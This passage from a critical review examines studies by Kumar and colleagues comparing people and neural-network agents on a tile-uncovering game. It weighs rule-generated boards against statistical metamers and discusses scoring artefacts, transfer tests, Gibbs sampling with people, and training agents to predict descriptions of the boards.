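That design may be a poor fit for the tile game. If the network compares the raw codes for covered, red and blue, as the article describes, each entry in the table is 1 if two tiles are in the same state and 0 otherwise. On a board with one red and one blue tile uncovered, the table shows that these two tiles differ from each other and from the rest, but it would be identical if their colours were swapped. The network would then have no information about which of the two to search around.

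When Kumar and colleagues pooled the results across the eight rules, all three designs did better on metamers than on rule-generated boards, with t-values of −5.1 for the Episodic Planning Network, −8.9 for the transformer and −3.5 for CoRelNet. Each design did better on the metamers for six rules and on the rule-generated boards for the other two, but those two rules were not the same for every design.

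| Network | Better on rule-generated boards | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|
| Main LSTM agent | Rectangle, cross | Tree, zigzag |
| Episodic Planning Network | Connected, pyramid | None |
| Transformer | Connected, tree | None |
| CoRelNet | Symmetry, connected | None |

The connected rule gave one of the two clearest results for the main agent, which did better on the metamers than on the rule's loops. This result reversed in the other three networks, which had different architectures and did much better on the loops, with t-values between 80 and 94.

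The result for the copy rule also holds up, and it is the study's strongest evidence of a difference between people and the networks. Copy is the only rule for which all four networks did significantly better on the metamers, while people did better on the copy boards. Even the transformer, which can compare distant tiles directly, and CoRelNet, which is built around sameness, did better on the metamers.

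The additional networks are weaker evidence about strong players. The main agent typically outperformed them, even though they played four times as many games and Kumar and colleagues tuned their settings the same way. A network that has not learned to play well may do better on one set for reasons that have little to do with rules. Still, the results make it unlikely that the pooled preference for metamers is specific to the LSTM agent.

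### Choices on half-finished boards

Total scores don't show which clicks made the difference, so Kumar and colleagues also looked at individual choices. They selected partly uncovered boards from four rules for which the agent's scores on the two sets differed especially widely. For each board, they calculated how likely the agent was to make each possible next click. They showed the same boards to ten people per rule who had just played boards of that kind, and recorded where each person clicked.

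On the symmetry board, the agent tended to click a tile that had to be blue if the pattern was symmetrical. Most people clicked a tile that had to be red, and the others chose tiles that could still have been red.

On the pyramid board, the agent clicked below the base, where every tile was blue. Most people continued the base.

On the copy board, all ten people clicked near where the second block belonged, and five of them chose a tile that was certain to be red. The agent did not click near there.

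On the connected board, all ten people chose a tile that would close the loop, while the agent chose one that might not.

These choices are more direct evidence about rules than the scores are. A player who knows only that red tiles tend to touch has no reason to click at the exact point in a distant part of the board where a copy should continue. The copy board is again the most convincing example, because a general liking for tidy or connected shapes could also explain why people close a loop or fill out the base of a pyramid.

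But the evidence is only illustrative. Kumar and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and they chose rules where they already knew the agent's scores differed greatly. Ten people are also too few for a precise estimate. If five of ten pick a certain red tile on the copy board, the true share among all such players could plausibly be from 19 to 81 per cent.

Most people used the symmetry on the symmetry board, yet over whole games people did no better on symmetry boards than on their metamers. Kumar and colleagues suggest that symmetry may be hard to recognise in this game. People may notice it only after many tiles are visible, when they have already uncovered most of the blue tiles they will find. The symmetry metamers also differed from the originals in two of the measured statistics, which could have made the metamers easier and hidden an advantage on the symmetry boards.

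### Testing agents on boards they had not practised

In the main comparison, one agent trains on the rule-generated boards and another on the metamers. The second agent may have had boards that were easier to learn from. Kumar and colleagues therefore took agents trained only on rule-generated boards and tested them on metamers of the same rule.

For some of the rules Kumar and colleagues tested, the agents did as well on the metamers as on new boards made by their own rule, or even better. An agent that had come to depend on the rule should do worse on boards that break it. Kumar and colleagues ran this test only on the rules where people and agents differed most, so we can't tell from it how common the result is.

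A broader test used one agent trained on a mixture of all eight rules, so the kind of board could change from one game to the next. The agent never saw a metamer during training, but for seven of the eight rules it did at least as well on the metamers as on the rule-based boards.

This is some of the best evidence in the study that the agents had not learned the rules, because a single network played both kinds of board after the same training. But "as well or better" counts ties as support, and a tie could mean that the metamers were easier in some other way that made up for the missing rule. There is also no human result to compare it with, since each person played only one kind of board. Someone who had played 24 games on pyramids might do worse on pyramid metamers than someone who had not played on pyramids, which would be good evidence that the first person was relying on the rule.

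Kumar and colleagues also trained agents on one rule and tested them on all the others. Agents performed about the same on copy boards whichever rule they had trained on. Those that had practised on copy boards for two million games had little advantage over those that had practised on other rules, such as crosses or trees, so what they learned was apparently not specific to copying.

Training on the zigzag metamers led to good performance on all the other metamer sets. Kumar and colleagues take this to mean that the statistics of the zigzag metamers help a network learn the others. The result also suggests that metamers made from very different rules have something in common. This may come from the masked-prediction networks that produced the boards, which all had the same three-layer design and may have introduced similar patterns into every set.

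## Do the results show that people use rules and networks use statistics?

The results show that people and the agents in these studies learned different things, but not that people used rules and agents used statistics. People's familiarity with regular shapes, and peculiarities that the agents share with the network that made the metamers, could together produce much the same scores.

Kumar and colleagues (2023) describe the crossed result as "consistent with" the idea that people use rules and common networks use statistics. Drawing that conclusion from the scores requires four premises.

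1. The two sets of boards differ only in that a rule made one of them.
2. Apart from the rule, neither set is harder than the other for any kind of learner.
3. A player who does better on the rule-generated boards is using the rule, and one who does at least as well on the metamers is using statistics.
4. People and agents played on equal terms, so any difference between them comes from their inductive biases.

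None of these is true exactly as written, but weaker versions may still support part of the conclusion.

### A difference that only people exploit

The rule-based boards and their metamers can't differ only in the rule, because breaking a rule always changes some other statistic. Kumar and colleagues could drop the premise that they do and rely on the crossed pattern, in which people do better on the rule-based boards and agents do better on the metamers. Anything that made the metamers harder for everyone would make agents do worse on them too.

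Kumar and colleagues use this kind of argument about distance in their first study. Red tiles cluster to a similar degree in both sets, so a tendency to search nearby could explain why people play better overall, but not why people do better on one set and agents on the other.

People's advantage must therefore come from something they use more than the agents do. That could be the rule, but it could also be straight edges, filled corners or closed outlines, if people notice these more readily than the agents do.

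### Metamers made by a network

A board's difficulty depends on what the player expects, so two sets of boards can't be equally hard for every learner. The neighbour-relative score adjusts only for how hard the boards are for one simple strategy.

A more specific worry is that a neural network made the metamers, so they may suit other neural networks. Kumar and colleagues noted in 2021 that networks learned the metamers more easily than the boards made by their grammar. In the 2023 article, they concede the worry and add that they wanted to "distill" the masked-prediction network's own biases into the metamers.

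Suppose, for example, that a player has to choose between two covered tiles, X and Y. In this position on rule-generated boards, X is red 50 per cent of the time and Y 90 per cent, but the masked-prediction network has learned these probabilities the wrong way round. Because the metamers come from the network's predictions, its error is true of the metamer boards, where X is red 90 per cent of the time and Y only 50 per cent.

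One player clicks Y, and another makes the network's mistake and clicks X. Their chances of uncovering a blue tile are:

| Player's choice | Rule-generated boards | Metamer boards |
|---|---|---|
| Y | 10% | 50% |
| X | 50% | 10% |

The result is a complete crossover, but neither player has to know a rule. The player who clicks Y may have noticed only that such tiles are usually red. The crossover requires only that agents make some of the same mistakes as the masked-prediction network and that people do not.

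The example applies most directly to the agents that trained on rule-generated boards and then played metamers. In the main comparison, a separate agent practised on the metamers, so it could learn their regularities whatever its initial tendencies. A bias shared with the masked-prediction network would then make those regularities easier to learn.

Kumar and colleagues can fairly reply that this is part of what they set out to measure. If networks do well on boards that carry another network's biases, and people do not, then the networks share something that people lack. The convolutional agent had a different first layer from the masked-prediction network and learned from rewards instead of by predicting hidden tiles, so the shared bias would have to be fairly general.

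This reply supports the claim that people and networks differ, but it also means that the metamers are not neutral boards with only the rule removed, because the network that made them added something too. An agent may score well on them because it resembles that network, rather than because it relies on the statistics of the original boards.

The choice of stimuli can create an apparent difference between people and networks, as in an example from vision research. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, re-examined earlier work on the smallest crops of photographs that people can still recognise. In that work, making the crops slightly smaller sharply reduced people's recognition but reduced the networks' recognition much less. But these were the smallest crops that people could recognise, not the smallest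 that the networks could. When Funke and colleagues searched for the smallest crops that a network could recognise, its recognition also fell sharply when those crops were made smaller.

### Does the crossover depend on how the game is scored?

A comparison between two gaps can depend on the units. Suppose that people and an agent uncover these average numbers of blue tiles:

| | Rule-generated boards | Metamer boards | Gap | Gap between square roots | Gap between logarithms |
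|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Agent | 16 | 25 | 9 | 1 | 0.45 |

The agent has the larger gap if the experimenter counts tiles, the gaps are equal if the experimenter takes square roots of the counts, and people have the larger gap if the experimenter takes logarithms. All three scales put the four averages in the same order. Nothing about the game determines which scale best measures what a player has learned, so an experimenter could use these figures to argue either that people depend more on the rule or that the agent does.

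The psychologist Geoffrey Loftus raised this problem in 1978 for experiments on memory. It does not arise when the results cross. Suppose people uncover 4 blue tiles on the rule-generated boards and 25 on the metamers, while the agent uncovers 16 and 9. Any rescaling that preserves the order of these four numbers still has people doing better on the first set and the agent doing better on the second. A crossover is therefore much better evidence than a significant difference between gaps. In the 2023 study, the results for people and the main agent crossed on five of the eight rules.

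Even a crossover is certain to survive rescaling only if the experimenter rescales the averages. Rescaling each game before averaging can change their order. For example, two games with 0 and 10 blue tiles average 5, while two games with 4 each average 4. After taking square roots, the averages are about 1.6 and 2, so the order is reversed. Medians are much less sensitive to this, and Kumar and colleagues could report them alongside the averages.

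The neighbour-relative score raises a further problem because it rescales each board differently. People and agents who play the same board get the same adjustment, so whoever uncovers fewer blue tiles on that board stays ahead. The overall average can still change, because dividing by the standard deviation gives some boards more weight than others. But the rule-generated boards and the metamers have different baselines, so the adjustment can change how performance on one type compares with performance on the other.

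Suppose that the simple strategy averages 12 blue tiles on the rule-generated boards and 9 on the metamers, with a standard deviation of 2 on both:

| | Blue tiles, rule-generated | Blue tiles, metamer | Score, rule-generated | Score, metamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 7 | 10 | −2.5 | +0.5 |
| Agent | 9 | 8 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Perfect player | 0 | 0 | −6.0 | −4.5 |

The agent uncovers fewer blue tiles on the metamers, but its neighbour-relative score is better on the rule-generated boards. On that score, even a player who never uncovers a blue tile appears to do better on the rule-generated boards. The comparison between people and the agent is more stable, since on both measures people do better on the rule-generated boards and the agent does better on the metamers.

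For this reason, the finding that the agent beat people on the metamers is safer than the finding that it did better on the metamers than on the rule-generated boards. In the 2023 study, which used neighbour-relative scores, the agents' lead over people on the metamers was not significant when Kumar and colleagues pooled the rules. The main comparisons in the 2021 study used plain counts of blue tiles and did show a crossover, so the pattern does not depend entirely on the score adjustment.

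### How many abilities does a crossover imply?

Suppose that one underlying ability determined how well a player did on both rule-generated boards and metamers, and that each score either always rose or always fell as that ability increased. If experimenters plotted each player as a point, with one score on each axis, all the points would lie on a single curve that either always rises or always falls.

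In 1988, John Dunn and Kim Kirsner proposed that researchers plot scores on one task against scores on another and look for results that no steadily rising or steadily falling curve can fit. They called such a result a reversed association, and the 2021 study contains one. People beat the fully connected agent on both sets of boards, so a curve through their two points must rise. But people beat the convolutional agent on the rule-generated boards and lost to it on the metamers, so the curve must fall between those two points.

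The players therefore differ in at least two ways. One is probably how well they use the closeness of red tiles, since the convolutional layer was included to help with that. The other could be the use of rules, familiarity with regular shapes, or similarity to the network that made the metamers. We can't tell which from the pattern of scores.

### Does a better score show that a player used the rule?

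A person can do well on a board with a pyramid in several ways. They may work out from earlier boards that every pattern in the set is a pyramid. They may not expect a pyramid but recognise it once part of it is visible. Or they may just expect patterns to have even sides and no holes. Only the first requires the person to infer a rule for the whole set, but all three would help people do better on pyramids than on metamers with uneven sides.

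Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that people's knowledge of shapes such as rectangles may have helped them. They could add that knowing what a rectangle is amounts to having an abstract rule. Their hypothesis allows for people learning such rules over a lifetime, so prior knowledge doesn't contradict it.

This is a fair defence of the claim that people use abstract concepts. The broader claim, that people are predisposed towards abstract structure, should also hold for rules that nobody has met before, where knowing many familiar shapes would help little. Of the eight rules, copy comes closest to testing this, because the block to be copied is random.

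On crosses, the main agent did better on the rule-generated boards than on the metamers by an even wider margin than people did. The premise that a better score on rule-generated boards shows use of the rule therefore implies, oddly, that the agent relied on the cross rule more than people did. Kumar and colleagues accept that the agent could learn some abstractions, and they name crosses and rectangles as the exceptions. But the cross metamers may have been unusually hard. If so, quirks of the metamers could also explain some of people's advantage on other rules.

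Researchers may be too quick to decide that a network has learned a concept, as well as that it hasn't. In another case study, Funke and colleagues trained a network to tell closed outlines from open ones. It did very well, but a network that could use only small patches of the image also did well. Local details were enough for much of the task, so the first network may have succeeded without learning what it means for an outline to be closed.

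The other half of the premise is also weak, because a good score on metamers doesn't necessarily show reliance on statistics. In the main comparison, the agent that played the metamers had never seen a rule-generated board, so its score doesn't show what a different agent learned from the rule. An agent could know the rectangle rule perfectly and still score worse than another agent that had practised on easier boards. The transfer tests avoid this problem because the same agent played both sets.

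Even a player who knows the rule may gain nothing from it. Imagine a long strip of tiles on which exactly three tiles in a row are red. One of the three is visible, and it is equally likely to be the left, middle or right one. A player who knows the rule can do no better than to click next to the visible tile:

- With probability 1/3, that tile is blue. The visible tile must then be at the other end of the run, so the player finds the remaining two without another mistake.
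- With probability 2/3, that tile is red. The last red tile is then equally likely to be at either end of the pair, so the player uncovers another half a blue tile on average.

The expected number of blue tiles is

1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3

Now take the simple strategy, which clicks at random next to known red tiles. If the visible tile is at one end of the run, this strategy uncovers a blue tile three times in four. If the visible tile is in the middle, it does so half the time. The average is

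(3/4 + 1/2 + 3/4) / 3 = 2/3

Every strip follows the rule, but knowing the rule doesn't reduce the number of clicks. So if an agent shows no advantage on rule-generated boards, the experimenter first has to work out how much knowing the rule could have helped. This is easy to estimate for rectangles. A program can list all 784 rectangles, cross off those that conflict with the visible tiles, and click the tile that is red in the most remaining rectangles. If an agent scored close to this program, it would have gained nearly all the benefit the rule can give, whatever its score on metamers.

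### Did people and agents play on equal terms?

The agents had far more practice at the games than the people, who had far more experience of everything else. Each main agent trained on two million games in 2023, while the people played for about ten minutes. At about 25 seconds a board, a person would need 19 months without a break to play two million games.

*A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* describes this as a general difficulty. An algorithm has only the skills it learned in training, while a person cannot set aside what they know from elsewhere. People also get tired, unlike algorithms.

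Kumar and colleagues can reply that their hypothesis is about the biases people and networks bring to the game, wherever those come from. A general advantage in experience would help people on both sets, so it would not produce a crossover by itself. This reply works if the conclusion is only about these people and these agents, but not if it is about neural networks in general, because experience of regular shapes in particular could produce the crossover, and nobody gave the agents that experience.

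Suitable training can sometimes give networks what looks like a human strength. *Noise increases the correspondence between artificial and human vision* discusses work by Jang and colleagues, who trained networks on noisy images and found that they then coped better with natural weather conditions. But it also cites work in which networks trained on one kind of distortion failed on another that people see as very similar. Relevant training may therefore narrow the gap between people and networks without removing every difference in how they generalise.

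Andrew Lampinen found a clearer case of an unfair comparison in research on language. Earlier work had suggested that language models were worse than people at handling sentences with clauses nested inside one another, but only the people had received instructions and training. When Lampinen gave large models a short prompt with examples, they did better than the people had.

In the tile studies, by contrast, people had less practice than the networks. Kumar and colleagues cite evidence that people learn rules from a few examples and statistics from many. Twenty-four boards might then be enough to find a rule but too few to learn the regularities of a set of metamers. Kumar and colleagues also point out that people can learn statistical patterns, so people's weaker results on the metamers may only reflect too little practice.

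### Knowledge that the scores may miss

The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines should separate competence (the knowledge a system has) from performance (what it does in a particular test). A system may perform badly because the test makes that knowledge hard to use.

Differences in effort may partly explain people's results. Their only incentive was to save time, so someone in a hurry might do better to click quickly than to stop and think. People would be more tempted to do this on the metamers, where thinking about the pattern seldom helps. They may therefore have tried less hard on those, which would have widened the gap in their performance between the two sets.

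Chance may cause some of the agents' mistakes, because an agent chooses each click at random according to the probabilities its network outputs. Even if the network gives a 95 per cent probability to a correct tile every time, the agent makes at least one wrong click in 40 per cent of ten-click games. An experimenter could check how much this matters by making the agent always take its most probable click.

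A simpler objection is that the agents were too small to learn the rules. Kumar and colleagues answer that the same architectures often beat people on the metamers, so they were not too weak for the game. This is good evidence against a general lack of capacity, but a network may have enough capacity to learn the regularities of copy metamers and too little to compare two distant blocks tile by tile.

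Funke and colleagues found a similar problem with the suggestion that some visual reasoning tasks require feedback connections, which carry signals from later stages of processing back to earlier ones. They found that a network without such connections could learn the tasks. The earlier failures had shown the limits of particular networks under particular training. In 2021, Kumar and colleagues likewise said they were not claiming that networks can't meta-learn a bias towards rules.

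### Were the agents independent of one another?

Each human score came from a different person, but the 15 agent scores per set in the 2023 study may all have come from one trained network. A caption in the article suggests otherwise, describing each dot on a graph as the average of an individual person or agent, but "agent" could also mean one run of the same network.

The number of networks could matter a great deal. Suppose that repeated runs of one network have a standard deviation of 0.1, but that networks retrained from different random seeds have a standard deviation of 0.3. An agent trained on rule-generated boards and another trained on metamers differ by 0.4. If the 15 runs on each side are treated as independent agents, the standard error is

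√(2 × 0.1² / 15) ≈ 0.04

and the difference is about 11 standard errors, which looks overwhelming. But if there is only one network on each side, the standard error has to include the variation between seeds:

√(2 × (0.3² + 0.1² / 15)) ≈ 0.43

The same difference is now less than one standard error. The experimenter would have to train more networks, because running each one more often would leave the variation between seeds unchanged. These figures are invented, and the real variation between seeds may be smaller, but the published tests can't rule out this kind of problem if each set had only one network.

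### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The most direct way to test whether the metamers favour networks is to make them without a network. An experimenter could keep the Gibbs sampling and replace the masked-prediction network with a table of counts. Each tile away from the edge has eight neighbours, which can be coloured in 256 ways. For each colouring, the table would record how often the middle tile is red on rule-generated boards. Edge tiles would need separate tables, and colourings that never occur would need a default probability. If the agents still beat people on these metamers, peculiarities of the masked-prediction network could not explain their lead.

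Another method starts from a rule-generated board and repeatedly swaps a red tile with a blue one, keeping only the swaps that hardly change the measured statistics. Each metamer then has nearly the same statistics as a particular rule-generated board, rather than just belonging to a set with a similar average. The limit on change can't be too strict, because turning a two-by-four rectangle into an irregular patch with the same second-order statistic of 60 may take two swaps, with a board that scores 56 in between. If no change were allowed, the procedure would reject the first swap.

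An experimenter could also make metamers of the metamers by training a new masked-prediction network on the first set and sampling a second set from it. The first set has already lost much of the rule, so this step can remove less of it. If agents again did better on the new set and people again did worse, then passing boards through a network probably produces much of the effect.

*Visual Processing and Latent Representations in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Funke, 2023) shows why comparing two synthetic sets is different from comparing a synthetic set with an original. An influential study of peripheral vision had found that people could not tell certain pairs of synthesised images apart. But the study never compared the synthesised images with the original photographs, so it did not show that the two would look the same. The tile studies, by contrast, compare originals with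 synthetic boards but never compare two synthetic sets.

To test whether people rely on rules or on familiar shapes, an experimenter could invent an irregular shape of eight red tiles and place it at a random position on every board. "This shape, somewhere on the board" is just as much a rule as "a two-by-four rectangle, somewhere on the board", but nobody has seen the shape before. People who depend on familiar shapes should do much worse with it than with the rectangle, even after many boards. People who infer the rule should start badly but do about as well as with the rectangle once they have learned the shape.

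Finally, people could practise for much longer. Two thousand boards would take about 14 hours, which is feasible over a few weeks. The experimenter could pay participants more for uncovering fewer blue tiles. One group would practise on rule-generated boards and another on metamers. If the metamer group caught up with the agents, lack of practice would explain people's poor results on the metamers. The experimenter could then switch the rule group to metamers without telling them. If they had come to rely on the rule, their scores should drop below those of people new to the game, at least until they noticed the change.

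## What happens when people's own expectations supply the boards?

Kumar and colleagues wrote the rules themselves for their 2021 and 2023 studies, so people's advantage could have depended on the shapes the researchers chose. In 2022, the team used people's expectations to determine the boards. People again did better on these boards than on a control set, while an agent again did worse. When the team trained the agent to predict descriptions of the boards while it played, it also did better on the boards based on people's expectations.

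### Gibbs sampling with people

The boards come from a version of Gibbs sampling in which people supply the updates. *Gibbs Sampling with People* (Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method using sliders. In one experiment, a participant saw a word such as "lavender" and a colour defined by its hue, saturation and lightness. They used a slider to adjust only one of the three, making the colour match the word as well as possible. The next participant started from that colour and adjusted a different one.

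Kumar and colleagues replaced the slider with a choice between two colours for one hidden tile of a 4 by 4 board. They told participants to assume that a very simple rule had produced the board. Each answer became part of the next person's board, which had a different tile hidden. Harrison and colleagues mention an even closer precedent, in which people filled in missing outcomes in a series of coin flips.

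To explain why such a chain reveals what people expect, Harrison and colleagues assume that a participant gives each option a value, consisting of a fixed part ℓ and some random noise, and picks the option with the higher total. If the noise is independent for each option and follows a Gumbel distribution (similar to a bell curve, but lopsided), the probability of choosing red is

P(red) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(ℓ_red − ℓ_blue)))

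where γ is larger when there is less noise. For the tile task, ℓ could be the logarithm of p, the probability that a person gives to the whole board if a simple rule made it. In the long run, the chain then visits each board in proportion to p^γ.

The chain visits boards in proportion to people's expectations only when γ = 1. Suppose that people consider one board four times as likely as another that differs from it in a single tile. With γ = 1, they choose the likelier colour for that tile 80 per cent of the time, and the chain visits the likelier board four times as often as the other. With γ = 2, they choose it 94 per cent of the time, and the chain visits the likelier board 16 times as often. The experimenter sees only the choices, and so cannot distinguish strong expectations with a lot of noise from weaker expectations with less noise.

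A little noise is useful, because without it a chain can get stuck on one board, as the metamer sampler would with perfect predictions.

### When people's expectations differ

This account treats differences between people as part of the noise. Navarro, Perfors and colleagues found in *When extremists win* that such differences can badly distort the results of a related method, iterated learning, in which each person learns from the previous person's answers. They asked Americans and Australians who would win an Australian election, after a friend who had been drinking recommended a candidate. Americans mostly followed the friend, while Australians tended to choose Malcolm Turnbull whatever the friend advised. In simulated chains built from these answers, people with firm opinions had a disproportionate influence, and Turnbull became the most common answer once 10 to 20 per cent of participants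 were Australian.

A chain of single-tile guesses can also leave almost no trace of people's firm opinions. Suppose that half the participants are certain that a simple rule makes every tile the same colour. They continue the pattern when the 15 visible tiles match, and guess when they don't. The other half always guess. Averaged over the two groups, participants expect about 50 per cent of boards to be single-coloured. But when the visible tiles match, the next answer matches them only 75 per cent of the time, and when the visible tiles differ, either colour is equally likely. In the long run, the chain visits each of the two single-coloured boards three times as often as each of the other 65,534, so together they make up about one in 11,000 of the boards visited.

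The real chains produced recognisable lines, letters and other shapes. Most participants must therefore have agreed about most tiles, at least on those boards.

### The boards and their controls

Kumar and colleagues ran 100 chains with 272 participants. Each chain started from a random board and went through 15 sweeps of the 16 tiles, for a total of 24,000 guesses across all chains, or about 88 per person. The team kept the 500 most frequent boards. This removes many boards left over from the random starts or from careless answers, but it probably also makes the set more regular than people's expectations are.

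The question mentions a very simple rule, so the boards show what people think simple rules produce. They don't show whether people would look for a rule without the hint.

To make the control boards, Kumar and colleagues trained a small masked-prediction network on the human-elicited boards and sampled from it. Both sets come from Gibbs sampling, but people filled in the hidden tiles for the human-elicited boards and the network filled them in for the controls.

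To check that the two sets of boards match, Kumar and colleagues report the number of red tiles. The human-elicited boards averaged 8.4 red tiles out of 16 (standard deviation 2.26) and the control boards 7.4 (standard deviation 2.01), a difference that was not significant (p = 0.12). But the difference is nearly half a standard deviation. The p-value is about what a t-test would give with 24 boards from each set, the number each person played. With samples of that size, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −0.2 to 2.2 tiles.

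Fewer red tiles also mean more blue ones to uncover by mistake. The neighbour-relative score corrects for at least some of this. The mismatch can't easily explain why the agent did better on the control boards, but it could have helped make them harder for people.

### People and agents on the two sets

Fifty people played each set of boards without practice and did better on the human-elicited boards (p < 0.0001). The agent trained only on human-elicited boards, for a million games, but still did better on the control boards (p < 0.0001).

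This is stronger evidence than the main comparisons in the other two studies, where a separate agent practised on each set. Kumar and colleagues also trained the agent 15 times from scratch and ran each trained copy 15 times on each set, so the result is unlikely to be due to one unusual training run.

Kumar and colleagues take the set of boards on which a player does better as a sign of whose inductive bias the player shares. People do best on boards that come from people, and networks on boards that come from a network. This reading avoids having to define "abstract" or decide whether a regularity counts as a rule, but under it the result no longer directly supports the claim that people use rules and networks use statistics.

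Probability theory supports only part of this reading. On any set of boards, no player can do better on average than one who knows how likely each board is and plays optimally. People whose expectations matched the human-elicited boards should therefore have an advantage over agents on those boards, but they might do even better on an easier set. For example, someone who expected coin-toss boards and clicked at random would do no better on them than on any other boards with the same number of red tiles.

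An experimenter could test the reading more thoroughly with boards from several kinds of learner. In *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2024), for example, GPT-4 took the place of the human participants and filled in the missing number in a colour code. A language model could supply tile boards in the same way. If S(i, j) is the average score of player i on boards from source j, the experimenter would calculate

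S(i, j) − player i's average − source j's average + the overall average

This removes general differences in skill and difficulty. Lower scores are better, so if the interpretation is right, the result should be lowest when the player and the source are the same kind of learner.

### Teaching the agent to predict descriptions

Kumar and colleagues next tried to give the agent a more human-like bias. While it played, it had to predict an embedding of a description of the whole board. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and similar texts get similar numbers. The team used a version of the language model RoBERTa to turn each description into 768 numbers.

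The agent learns by reducing

loss = L_PPO(θ) + c × L_task(ψ̂, ψ)

Here θ is the agent's weights, and L_PPO is the usual loss for Proximal Policy Optimization, a reinforcement-learning method that limits how much each update changes the agent's behaviour. The embedding is ψ, the agent's prediction of it is ψ̂, and L_task is the average squared difference between their components. The coefficient c determines how much the predictions matter compared with playing well. Its value, about 0.49, was chosen by a search for good settings.

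The agent makes its prediction from a partly covered board, so it has to anticipate the hidden part of the pattern. It never receives the description as an input, in training or in the test. The descriptions can still affect its play, because the layers that process the board are used for both tasks.

The team compared five targets for these predictions:

- Human descriptions. Between 9 and 12 people described each board in as much detail as possible.
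- Coordinate lists. A template gave the row and column of every red tile.
- Programs without learned subroutines. A system called DreamCoder searched for short programs that draw the board by moving a pen and turning it.
- Programs with learned subroutines. DreamCoder could also save useful pieces of earlier programs and reuse them, such as a piece that draws a U shape.
- The board itself. The agent had to reconstruct the colours of all 16 tiles.

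DreamCoder's scoring favours short, accurate drawings. A program loses 10 points for each red tile it misses and 1 point for each move or turn with the pen down. A single red tile in the wrong place disqualifies it. The embedding for the two program targets came from the network that guides DreamCoder's search.

Boards that people described briefly also tended to have short programs when DreamCoder could use learned subroutines. This correlation was significantly weaker without the subroutines (p = 0.0034), so people's words and the subroutines seem to shorten descriptions of many of the same boards.

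### Which targets changed the agent's preference?

| What the agent also had to predict | Did better on | p |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Control boards | < 0.0001 |
| The board itself | No clear difference | 0.252 |
| Coordinate lists | Control boards | 0.0016 |
| Programs without subroutines | No clear difference | 0.11 |
| Programs with subroutines | Human-elicited boards | < 0.0001 |
| Human descriptions | Human-elicited boards | < 0.0001 |

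Human descriptions and programs with subroutines both gave agents a preference like people's. The agent with human descriptions also performed best on the human-elicited boards. It did worse than the original agent on the control boards (p = 0.021), so the descriptions had not simply made it a better player. Coordinate lists and plain reconstruction improved the agent's play on both sets of boards.

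Kumar and colleagues conclude that abstraction explains the difference. A coordinate list and a good human description both identify every red tile, but boards that are similar under one may not be similar under the other. If a U shape moves one column to the right, a person's description hardly changes, while every column number in the list does. An agent that expects a U but puts it in the wrong column will therefore probably have a small loss on the human description and a larger one on the list. This may encourage the agent to recognise the shape wherever it occurs.

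But RoBERTa was trained on ordinary text and may represent a phrase such as "a U shape" much better than a list of coordinates, so some of the difference could come from the quality of the embeddings rather than from abstraction. The programs help address this concern because they involve no human language. As a further check, Kumar and colleagues had the agent predict the internal activity of a plain network that had learned to fill in hidden tiles. This improved play on both sets but did not produce the human preference, so not every network's representation of the boards is enough to produce it.

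The comparison between the two kinds of program is less certain than it may look in the table. One agent had a clear preference and another had an unclear one (p = 0.11), but this alone does not show that the two preferences differ in size.

The fall on the control boards is also among the weaker results. The paper reports about a dozen tests, and a standard correction for that many would require a p-value below about 0.004. The original agent also had different training settings, because the team searched for them separately. For instance, it learned from batches of 16 examples, while the agents with an extra target learned from batches of 256. Those agents all had the same settings, so comparisons among them are more reliable than comparisons with the original agent.

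### Is a wider gap more human-like?

Kumar and colleagues measure human-likeness by the gap between an agent's two scores:

gap = score on control boards − score on human-elicited boards

Lower scores are better, so a positive gap means the agent does better on the human-elicited boards, as people do. The paper describes a higher gap as more human-like.

An earlier version of the study, *Using Natural Language to Guide Meta-Learning Agents towards Human-like Inductive Biases* by Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues, shows that a larger gap between the two sets of boards does not always mean a more human-like agent. Some participants in that version described the boards in as few words as possible. An agent trained to predict these short descriptions did better than people on the human-elicited boards. On the control boards it did worse than people, and even worse than the simple strategy used as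 a baseline. The paper calls this a "super-human" bias toward abstraction. The agent would be the most human-like by the gap measure, even though it did not match people on either set. The 2022 paper used only the detailed descriptions.

You also can't tell from a gap how well the agent plays, as some invented scores show. The last column is the straight-line distance from a player's pair of scores to people's pair.

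| | Human-elicited boards | Control boards | Gap | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −1.0 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Agent A | −1.1 | −0.6 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| Agent B | −0.4 | +0.2 | 0.6 | 0.85 |
| Agent C | −1.4 | +0.5 | 1.9 | 0.98 |

Agent B has exactly the same gap as people but plays much worse on both sets. Agent C has the widest gap and is the least like people. Agent A resembles people most, even though its gap is smaller than theirs.

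A fall in performance can still reasonably count as a step toward human-likeness, because people find the control boards hard and a good model of people should make their mistakes. But the agent's score then has to move toward people's score without falling below it. All the agents trained only on human-elicited boards, so the experimenter also has to rule out that an agent does worse on the control boards just because it has adapted more closely to its training boards. One way to check would be to test the agents on further sets of boards, including some that people find easy but that did not come from the chains. An agent with human-like expectations should do well on those easy boards too.

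Even matching both averages would be weak evidence, because two players can uncover the same number of blue tiles by making different mistakes. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (Ellis, 2023) uses a more demanding measure for a different task. People saw a few numbers, such as 16, 8, 2 and 64, and rated how likely other numbers were to belong to the same concept. Ellis's model proposes concepts in English and weighs them by a prior fitted to people's ratings. Its score measures how well it predicts ratings left out of the fitting. Since the examples don't determine a right answer, a model can't score well just by being good at the task.

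Ellis found that the model fitted people's ratings much less well when it expressed concepts as Python programs instead of English, even with an adjusted prior. In the tile study, language and programs with subroutines both reversed the agent's preference, though a finer measure might have shown a difference between them.

For the tile game, an experimenter could record which tile people click on each partly uncovered board and calculate

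−(1/n) × Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

where sᵢ is the board as the person saw it, aᵢ is the tile they clicked, and π is the probability that the agent gives to that click. A lower value means that the agent predicts people's choices better. An agent that fails on the control boards in its own peculiar way would score badly, however wide its gap.

### Other ways to elicit people's expectations

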